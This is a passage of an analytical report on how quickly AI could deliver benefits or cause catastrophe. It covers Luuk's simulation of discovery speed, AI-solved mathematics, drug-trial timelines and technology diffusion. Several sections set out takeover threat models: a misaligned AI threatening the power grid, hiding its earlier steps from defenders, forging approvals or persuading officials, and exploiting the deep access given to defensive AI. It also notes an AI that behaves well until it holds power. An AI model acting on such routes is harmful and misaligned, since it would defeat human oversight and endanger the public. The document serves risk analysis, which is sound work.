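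A takeover requires broader control than sabotage does. Controlling one bank or ministry does not give control of a country, and taking over one country leaves others that can resist. Conversable Economist includes organisational and political change among the things that could hold back economic growth even when AI is very capable. A takeover is itself an organisational and political change, and most people would oppose it.

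Destroying a complex system is easier than building one because it can fail in many ways but work in only a few. This is the best-supported reason to expect quick harm from AI, but of those reasons it would help an AI least in a takeover. An AI that brought down the grid could cut off the electricity to its own data centres. It could gain more by threatening the grid, since frightened people sometimes obey. Threats are the most direct way to turn the ability to cause damage into some control, but they also reveal an enemy and give a government a strong reason to find the machines the AI runs on.

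### How defenders change the timing

Jones's chain of 20 links leaves out the people who watch the important links and repair them, and AI can help them do it. Amodei expects defenders to have relatively good odds in computer security. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* (July 2026 draft) describes some progress in using AI to make software safer, but says attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

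Weak links explain part of the attackers' advantage. A defender has to find the flaws in every important system, write fixes and get each organisation to install them, while an attacker can look for one organisation that hasn't installed them yet. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing fixes more easily than installing them, because installation depends on people who may be afraid of interrupting a hospital or a railway. Slow adoption of a useful technology then prolongs its dangers.

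Defenders can also respond once an attack has begun, by disconnecting machines, cancelling stolen passwords and restoring lost data. This mostly limits the harm from an attack meant to cause damage, but an attempt to gain control may give defenders a chance to respond after every step. An AI attempting a takeover would have to either finish before people understood what was happening or hide its earlier steps until the last one was ready. Moving fast makes hiding harder, because thousands of unusual transfers or messages are easier to notice in an hour than spread over a year. A digital takeover that took a year to prepare might still happen before a cure that took ten years to develop, but its opponents would have had a year to discover it.

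### A simulation of fast and slow tests

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu asks how quickly a superintelligent AI could gain the knowledge it would need to cause a catastrophe. Luuk simulates agents that make discoveries by choosing ideas and testing them one at a time.

The model has 100 possible discoveries. An agent can test one only after confirming the others it depends on, and several others affect the value of each. In the harder scenarios, the agent starts with 10% of the discoveries, and Luuk adds nine useless ideas for every real one. Intelligence is the probability β that the agent picks the most useful idea available instead of picking at random. A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long.

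If r is the share of available ideas that would help, an agent picks a helpful one with probability

β + (1 − β)r

Luuk gives a regular agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. When half of the ideas would help, the superintelligent agent finds a helpful one 1.7 times as fast. When only one in a hundred would help, it finds one 8.3 times as fast. However rare helpful ideas are, it is never more than 9 times as fast, which is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. For an agent that always picks a helpful idea, with a β of 1, the limit is 10 times.

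Luuk ran every scenario 100 times and measured how long each agent took to make all the useful discoveries it could. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical one. In the version with approvals, ten of the 100 discoveries need authorisation, so testing each of those ten takes 20 units instead of 1.

| Agent | Digital | Digital with slow approvals | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
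| Regular (β = 0.1) | 90 | 146 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | 10.5 | 51.5 | 979 |
| Perfect chooser (β = 1) | 9.4 | 50.3 | 902 |

The perfect chooser needs 902 units of time when tests are slow and 9.4 when they are fast, largely because of the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. Those totals equal the time needed for 9.0 slow tests and 9.4 fast ones, so the agent did about the same amount of work in both scenarios. Discoveries also depend on one another more heavily in the physical scenario, but this seems to have had little effect on the perfect chooser's total.

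In this model, superintelligence gives about the same speedup in both settings. The superintelligent agent is 8.6 times as fast as the regular one in the digital scenario and 8.9 times as fast in the physical one. Hacking is faster than biology because each answer comes sooner, and even the regular agent finishes the digital scenario in a tenth of the time that the perfect chooser needs for the physical one.

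The limit of 9 depends on the values Luuk chose. When the weaker agent has a β of 0.0009, the limit rises to 1,000, and the superintelligent agent is about 80 times as fast in the simulation. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. If they are much worse at choosing experiments than the regular agent, a superintelligence could have a far larger advantage, but the tests themselves would still take time.

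The simulation's fixed test length is a stronger assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to find quicker tests, run many at once and learn more from old data. Luuk replies that someone has to check a new method against reality before relying on it, and that running tests in parallel does not shorten a test that takes a year. Confirming a theory can also take a long time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. But Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation does not allow. The simulation also omits competition between agents and knowledge gained purely by reasoning.

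Slow approvals delay the most intelligent agents proportionally more. In the digital scenario, they make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long, but the regular agent only 1.6 times as long because it was already spending most of its time on useless ideas. Some human procedures might therefore remove most of the speed that intelligence gives a takeover attempt. However, agents in the simulation can't forge approvals or persuade people to grant them early, both of which a hostile AI would try.

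Luuk also sets out a chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks. A superintelligent AI must exist. It must have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, and must quickly turn that knowledge into control of something important. The knowledge and control together must be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the AI must use them to cause one. If one condition fails, a catastrophe could still happen more slowly or by another path. Luuk assigns no probabilities, so the chain does not show how likely a takeover is.

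Luuk expects an AI that needs new physical technology to fail at the step where it must acquire knowledge quickly, because experiments take months or years. This supports the view that physical limits would slow the physical route to a takeover much as they slow medicine. Luuk exempts purely digital domains, such as software vulnerabilities, financial manipulation and network intrusion. An AI can run tests at computer speed in those domains, and whether it succeeds quickly depends on how fast it can turn what it learns into control.

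The simulation represents that step only as a delay, with no defender who notices an intrusion and no official who refuses an order. Some people argue that every complex system has a flaw that leads to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk answers that the AI would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on how a particular bank, power company or ministry works, so making the model's AI more intelligent cannot settle the question.

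## The record of mathematics and of drug development

Luuk's simulation assumes that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. Mathematics and drug development are real examples of fast and slow testing. A computer can check a formal proof within a day or so, whereas a new drug needs years of testing in people before a regulator will approve it. In 2026 AI helped to solve dozens of famous mathematical problems, but its effect on the supply of new medicines is still hard to find in the statistics.

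### Six months of solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had been settled. AI systems and mathematicians, often working together, settled 32 of them in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were settled in any one year. The average over those years was less than one a year, so the recent pace is more than 60 times as fast.

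Counting mentions measures a problem's fame, which is only a rough guide to its difficulty or usefulness. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models pick the more important one in each pair. The change looks large by that ranking too, since a single OpenAI release covered 90 of the top 500.

OpenAI published that release, which contained about 700 papers on 372 problems, on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing worth publishing on about nine out of ten. But it had not tried for long. An average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

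Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, which a fast computer might find by trial and error. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI solutions to the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human solutions over the past decade.

Mathematicians can trust many of these results quickly because of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The most striking case, described in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on Friday 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean. By Saturday, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers and confirmed that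 every step was valid.

Only some of the problems in OpenAI's October release have proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 such problems, while Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, or about 156. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

Few people expected this. According to Understanding AI, skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

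Solving a mathematical problem does not immediately produce a practical benefit. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 sets of papers could do new things with them. Understanding those ideas takes time. In September, 28 Fields medalists warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 of their colleagues have signed it.

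The mathematical record is good evidence of how fast AI can search for answers that a computer can check, including some software flaws. It is weak evidence of how fast an AI could take power, because nobody can verify in advance that an official will cooperate, and because defenders, unlike mathematical problems, can adapt to an attack.

### Why the same speed does not carry over to the laboratory

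Benjamin Jones's model predicts large gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect the same pattern. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that once ideas cost almost nothing to produce, the laboratories and money needed to test them become the scarce resource. AI can already predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but a laboratory still has to make a material before anyone can measure its properties.

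An AI might try to avoid experiments by studying old medical records or running simulations. Tomašev and colleagues recommend both for discarding bad ideas early, but explain why neither can replace a trial. Records show which things occurred together, but that is often not enough to establish causation. Simulations are often crude, and an AI agent may find a solution that exploits an error in the simulation and fails in reality.

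Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that the less a field relies on pure deduction, the harder it is for AI, and medicine relies on it less than physics does.

### From candidate to approved drug

Before testing a drug in people, researchers choose a target in the body, design a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* puts this stage at four to seven years. Three phases of human trials follow. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a small group. Phase II tests for signs that the drug works in patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

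| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | about 40% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | about 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | |

The lengths, which add up to 10.5 years, are for 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates for the first two phases are historical averages in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The Phase III rate comes from Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Together, these rates mean that regulators approve about one in ten of the drugs that enter Phase I. For cancer drugs, the figure is below one in twenty.

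Costs are harder to divide by phase. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies that each took a biological drug to approval. The median company raised $108 million before its first trial, $246 million between the start of Phase II and the start of Phase III, and $173 million from then until approval. The average for that last stage was $697 million, because a few companies raised far more. These figures exclude companies that failed. When failures and the cost of capital are included, the three trial phases for a cancer drug cost an average of $671 million, and one widely used estimate for bringing any new drug to market is $2.6 billion.

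Failed candidates account for about 75% of the cost of developing a drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. If AI could identify every failure in advance, it could cut the cost of developing a new drug by up to three quarters. But the drugs that succeeded would still go through trials of the same length, so they might not arrive much sooner.

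The trials themselves are not getting shorter. Clinical development took 9.7 years for drugs that completed it in 2023, 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, matching the 2022 peak, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). These numbers come from IQVIA, a company that runs trials and collects data for drug makers. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) gave 9.3 years for 2024, so a change of a few months from one year to the next may mean little.

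### Approvals and the pipeline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a yearly count of novel drugs, meaning those with an active ingredient that it has not approved before. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives these totals:

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 |

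The FDA's main drug centre approved an average of 45.6 new drugs a year in the first half of the decade and 47.4 in the second. Approvals by a separate centre brought the 2025 total to 58.

The number of drugs in development has been growing for much longer. Citeline (2026), which has tracked drug development since 1980, reviews the worldwide pipeline every year. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the latest review counted 22,940 candidates at the start of 2026, down from 23,875 a year earlier. This was the first fall since the mid-1990s, though Citeline urges caution in interpreting it. Although the pipeline had gone three decades without a fall, approvals have been roughly flat over the last ten years.

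Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), or about one for every 290 candidates in the pipeline. The institute expects 70 to 80 launches a year over the next five years, based on the drugs already in late-stage trials and past success rates. The forecast therefore allows for little increase in launches from AI before 2031.

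The longer trend is worse. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly 80-fold over about six decades. Researchers call this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because computing became exponentially cheaper over the same period. Cheaper computing did not remove the bottleneck in drug development. But computers in those decades did much narrower work than today's AI, and other things also changed, including the cost of recruiting patients and the quality of the older drugs that a new one has to beat.

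### Waiting for biology and waiting for institutions

Part of the ten years is spent waiting for the body to respond. A drug takes time to act, side effects take time to appear, and researchers may have to wait years to see whether patients live longer. The rest is spent finding patients, signing contracts with hospitals, deciding whether to continue, and waiting for approval.

IQVIA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the ten years goes to institutions and recruitment. Trials that finished recruiting in 2025 had taken an average of 16.3 months to recruit, up from 14.9 months the year before. Gaps between trials added about 17 months to a drug's development in 2024, and they grew by three months in 2025. If each of three trials took the average time to recruit, recruitment would take about four of the ten years. The gaps would take more than a year and a half and review more than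 a year, leaving about three years for everything else. This calculation overstates the share due to institutions and recruitment, because trials follow their first patients while still recruiting the last, and Phase I trials need fewer people. Even so, institutions and recruitment may well account for half of the total.

A planned trial in people with early signs of the disease process behind Parkinson's shows how long preparation can take. Its organisers began designing it in 2022, the FDA cleared their first application in October 2024, and an ethics board approved the trial in August 2026. According to *Path to Prevention Platform Trial in Early-Stage Neuronal Alpha-Synuclein Disease*, the first American participant is expected in the last quarter of 2026, so four years will have passed before anyone takes a drug. Much of that time went on design, statistical modelling and negotiations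 with drug companies. AI could probably speed up the modelling, and perhaps the design, more than the negotiations.

Recruitment is partly a physical limit, because only so many people have a given disease and are willing to join a trial. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI could make recruitment harder if it designs treatments for narrower groups of patients, because fewer people would be eligible for each trial.

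The ten years it takes to develop a new drug are a poor guide to how long a hostile AI would need to develop a biological weapon. The AI would skip the half of the delay that comes from institutions. Phase III trials are so large because they have to prove a modest benefit to a regulator's standard, and the AI wouldn't need to do that either, so it would have only the laboratory work left to do.

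### What the Covid-19 vaccines compressed

Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. It gave the first volunteer a dose in March, began a 30,000-person Phase III trial in July and received emergency authorisation from the FDA in December. The process took eleven months. Amodei's figure of nine months matches the time from the first dose to authorisation.

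Most of the time saved came from how institutions acted. Companies prepared each phase before the previous one had finished, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined data as it came in. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for the trials within about three months. Scientists could also build on years of research on mRNA and related coronaviruses.

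Biology determined how long much of the rest took. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, and the trial counted infections only from two weeks after the second. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, but those six weeks would have left about two weeks to observe who fell ill. Regulators could have met his target only by accepting a quicker measure, such as antibody levels, or by letting researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

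The pandemic also made the trial quick. The virus was spreading so widely that 95 participants had caught Covid-19 by the first analysis. Ninety of them had received the placebo. Few diseases would allow a trial to give such a clear result within months.

### Osteoporosis

Osteoporosis is a useful test of what better predictions can do, because researchers have an unusually good animal model for it. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they respond similarly to drugs. Teslo, a co-founder of a project to speed up clinical trials, reports that 84% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

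She blames the cost of the trials. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, and fractures are fairly rare even among people at high risk. A Phase III trial therefore enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

Teslo uses this case against Amodei's suggestion, made in an interview, that better drugs could bring clinical trials down to about a year. She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She is right that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial. But a larger effect can shorten it, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients, or on the same number for much less time. So besides predicting which drugs will work, AI could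 shorten trials by designing drugs that work much better. It is unclear how much time this would save in osteoporosis, since a drug still needs time to strengthen bone and has to outperform existing treatments.

Trials can also save time by using a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as bone density, that predicts the outcome patients care about and changes sooner. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate for fractures. It was held up because different companies held the trial data, few had a reason to pay for work that would help all their competitors, and the approval process was long and unclear, rather than because of the science.

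The length of trials also affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts surrogates for blood cancers, but accepts them about half the time for solid tumours. If AI produces many good candidates and trials stay slow, companies will probably favour diseases whose treatments can be tested quickly. Treatments for ageing, which might take decades to prove, would come last.

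### AI-designed drugs in human trials

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that entered trials from 2015 onwards. Nearly 90% of those that completed Phase I succeeded, compared with 40% to 65% of drugs in the past. In Phase II, about 40% succeeded, the same as the historical average.

More recent data show much the same pattern. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small drug companies that use AI with similar companies that do not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, a substantially higher rate than for the other companies' programmes. Phase II success rates were about equal, and too few drugs had completed Phase III to compare. IQVIA checked that each AI programme had used AI, which makes the sample more reliable but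 also small.

The Phase I result may owe less to AI than it seems, because most of these programmes aim at targets that biologists already understand well, where a drug is less likely to have unexpected safety problems. But Roland fairly points out that if AI had merely pushed weak candidates through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II, and they did not.

Even if the Phase I advantage is real, it has a limited effect on the whole process. At past success rates, about 12% of drugs get through all three phases. Raising Phase I success to 75–90% and leaving the other phases unchanged would increase that to 17–21%. This would be valuable, but the trials would take as long as before. A larger improvement would require AI to choose better targets, which needs more data from people. Teslo calls this a feedback loop that can only run as fast as the trials that supply the data.

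AI has less to offer once a drug is in trials. Nobody can alter the molecule at that stage, and Owl Posting estimates that changing a trial's plan costs $150,000 to $300,000 and adds three to six months. A company might therefore be reluctant to act if an AI spotted a problem in the data. This argument rests on conversations with five people in or around the industry.

### What regulators have changed

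In 2025 the FDA began a priority voucher programme meant to cut its review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. The first approval under the programme helped bring an existing antibiotic back to the market. A voucher that works as planned saves eight to eleven months, which is less than a tenth of the time a drug usually takes to reach approval, and it doesn't shorten the trials.

The FDA's older fast programmes can take effect earlier, and 33 of the 46 novel drugs of 2025 used at least one. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* covers rare-disease drugs approved between 2020 and 2023. Those with fast-track or breakthrough status spent 7.2 years in clinical development, and those with neither spent 8.2. Accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogate endpoints, seems to save about three years. Some of these savings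 may appear only because the programmes attract drugs with strong early results, which would have moved quickly anyway.

Regulators have also begun to prepare for AI. Roland reports that the FDA has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in drug applications, and that Japan's drug agency has appointed a chief AI technology officer. Neither step directly shortens trials.

Teslo would go further and copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has been notified. People in the industry told her that this gets trials started about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA usually examines the plan as well. This change would shorten the feedback loop between trials and AI models, although results from large Phase III trials would still take time.

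### The ten-year delay in the evidence

The main weakness of all these statistics is that approvals trail discovery by a decade or more. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, published figures showing that a drug takes 11 to 16 years to reach the market, counted from its first patent filing or first human subject. Most of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2025 began between about 2009 and 2014. AlphaFold's predictions for nearly all human proteins appeared in 2021, so at the usual pace, a drug that started from one of them would arrive between 2032 and 2037. We can therefore infer very little from today's flat approvals about what AI will eventually do for medicine.

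The delay is longer when counted from the underlying science. A study cited in *Bridging the gap* found that drugs approved between 2010 and 2014 came a median of 36 years after research on their technology began, with the first 29 years passing before any clinical trial. AI might save more time in this early stage than in the trials, but the effect would take even longer to show up in approvals.

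Earlier stages of drug development should react sooner, but they show no surge so far either. The pipeline shrank and companies started slightly fewer Phase I trials in 2025 than in 2024. Those numbers are ambiguous, because an AI that was good at rejecting weak candidates would also reduce them. The Phase II success rate is more informative, because Phase II is the first real test of whether a drug works. AI-designed drugs have not yet done better there than other drugs.

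## The record of how new technologies spread

A working technology changes little until people use it, and it can take decades to spread, as steam power and electricity did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which they think will delay its benefits but also give society time to deal with its risks.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a classic theory of how innovations spread and divide the process into four stages. Narayanan's slide deck *AI as Normal Technology* gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down.

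| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

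A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to calling such a release diffusion, because diffusion depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day.

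Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars had to perform well in easy conditions before anyone let them collect data in harder ones, and the process took more than twenty years.

### How factories switched to electricity

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, list the horsepower of American factories by year. Electric motors supplied about 0.3% of it in 1889, and their share then grew as follows:

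| 1899 | 1904 | 1909 | 1914 | 1919 | 1925 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 25% | 39% | 55% | 73% | 82% |

Homes were slow too. David (1990) reports that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899.

The delay had a lot to do with how factories were laid out. A steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to rows of machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave each machine one. This saved energy, but Devine thinks it mattered more that factories could reorganise their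 work and get more out of the same labour and capital.

Factory productivity grew slowly at first, then much faster in the 1920s. By Devine's figures, output per hour of factory work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% in the following decade. David and Wright, who count capital as well as labour, find that productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Electricity may not explain all of that increase, but the timing is consistent with its spread. Steam had taken even longer to produce gains. An IMF (2025) article cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to matter.

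AI does not need new wiring or buildings, and most people can use it on a device they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. AI's spread is more like electricity's in the last stage, when organisations change how they work.

### Slow adoption as a limit on danger

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Many of the limits on an AI's power come from organisations and laws, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

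They expect organisations to be slowest to adopt AI where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models often fail in ways that testing did not reveal. For example, the health-software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

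The same example also counts against them, because it shows that hospitals do not always wait for proof that a tool works. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017, before a study showed how poorly it worked, and that it did not need FDA review.

Radiology fits their view better. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. City Journal reports that the FDA has now approved more than 1,200 AI tools, most of them for reading scans, up from about 40 ten years earlier. Yet forecasts still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists have some skill that AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of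 tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. An AI would get power over important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important ones, and a system that misread its instructions would fail those earlier tests. A system that behaved well until it had enough power could pass them, but they treat such deception as an engineering problem to solve during development and use.

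They base their case for safety mainly on people's ability to control AI through measures such as audits and monitoring, and only partly on slow adoption. They say that a reader could accept their economic forecast and reject their view of safety.

### Replies to the argument

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It points out that people often start using chatbots without asking their employers. A hospital might spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but any of its doctors can already describe a patient to ChatGPT.

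Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend on the question asked. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Both sides agree that many doctors use AI, but they disagree about how much of that use affects what happens to patients.

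More importantly, the forecasters argue that only a few adopters matter for their scenario: the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and use their own models as soon as they can. In a survey of government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The forecasters concede that industry faces more barriers, especially where AI needs robots or refitted factories. If they are right, AI could spread slowly through the economy, delaying most of its benefits, while the most powerful organisations adopt it early.

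They also suggest that self-driving cars may have needed twenty years because past AI learned inefficiently from data, not because of a fixed limit, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months. This objection is reasonable, though developers of an AI that learned more efficiently would still have to persuade a regulator that it was safe.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about AI. It puts AI in a different class from electricity because electricity gave people better tools to carry out their own plans, whereas AI can do the planning. That is a good reason not to assume that AI will spread at the same pace as electricity, but it doesn't show how fast AI will spread.

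The essay replies that intelligence has always helped people get power. The most powerful people are not the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. The essay's best evidence is that the American military already uses AI widely, and that the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its leading model for "all lawful purposes". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will be used for consequential decisions only after long testing elsewhere. Using AI to analyse military intelligence, however, does not give it command of troops.

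### A billion users and small gains

AI has spread very fast, measured by number of users. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted OpenAI's figures of 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed 1 billion active users, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch (CTV News).

The economic effect is much harder to see. American output per hour has been growing at about 2.5% a year, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* concludes that, after adjusting for the business cycle, the growth no longer looks like a technology boom. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology firms spent more on investment than they earned from their operations, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026).

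AI can spread quickly and still produce small gains, partly because most people use it for only a little of their work. Narayanan cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but AI use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. At that rate, even if people used AI for a tenth of their working hours, output would rise by only 2.5%. Use has grown a lot since 2024, and the models are far better, so today's effect could be several times larger than the study's and still be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth.

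GDP also largely leaves out the benefit of free services, including chatbots, as RAND explains. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported about 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users, so roughly 17 in 18 paid nothing.

Other gains never reach the wider economy. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or some other outside constraint holds up the rest. In law, both sides in a dispute can use AI to produce more documents without settling it any sooner. Jones and Tonetti model slow steps like these as weak links. If AI follows the pattern of electricity, larger gains could come once firms reorganise around it, and today's weak statistics would then be a poor guide to the 2030s.

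### What an attacker needs from diffusion

Slow adoption would close some routes to a takeover. If a ministry lets an AI approve payments and manage its files, a misaligned AI would already have the passwords and the staff's trust. Without that access, it would have to break in or persuade an official to help. An AI that relied on access people had given it might have to wait until much of society had adopted it, and by then people would probably have had many of its benefits.

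An AI willing to break into systems would not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people misusing AI can likewise cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. On misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. Thompson accepts their account of AI's slow economic effects but not their view of its risks.

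In cybersecurity, slow adoption of AI may even help attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and want them to use AI to find their own weaknesses. They also note that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting access to the best models would not protect these places for long. But a defensive AI works best with deep access to the system it protects, which would also be useful to a misaligned AI. Faster adoption would therefore reduce the danger from outside attackers but increase the danger from the defensive AI itself.

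### Criminals, governments and hospitals

If attackers adopt AI much faster than the institutions they attack, the danger could arrive well before the benefits. The evidence on criminals is mixed. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides the work of fraudsters on Dread, an underground forum, into six stages. Fraudsters often talked about AI in the early stages, where they discuss tools and techniques, and had begun to do so before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But AI featured in only 8 of more than 1,000 events in the two stages where they carry out the fraud and extract the money. The first mentions came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in one of those stages and 27 months after in the other.

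Forum posts show only what criminals discuss, and successful fraudsters have good reason to keep quiet. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use AI, also describes fairly modest uses. It objects to a popular term for AI-assisted hacking because most of what language models do in it is fairly basic programming.

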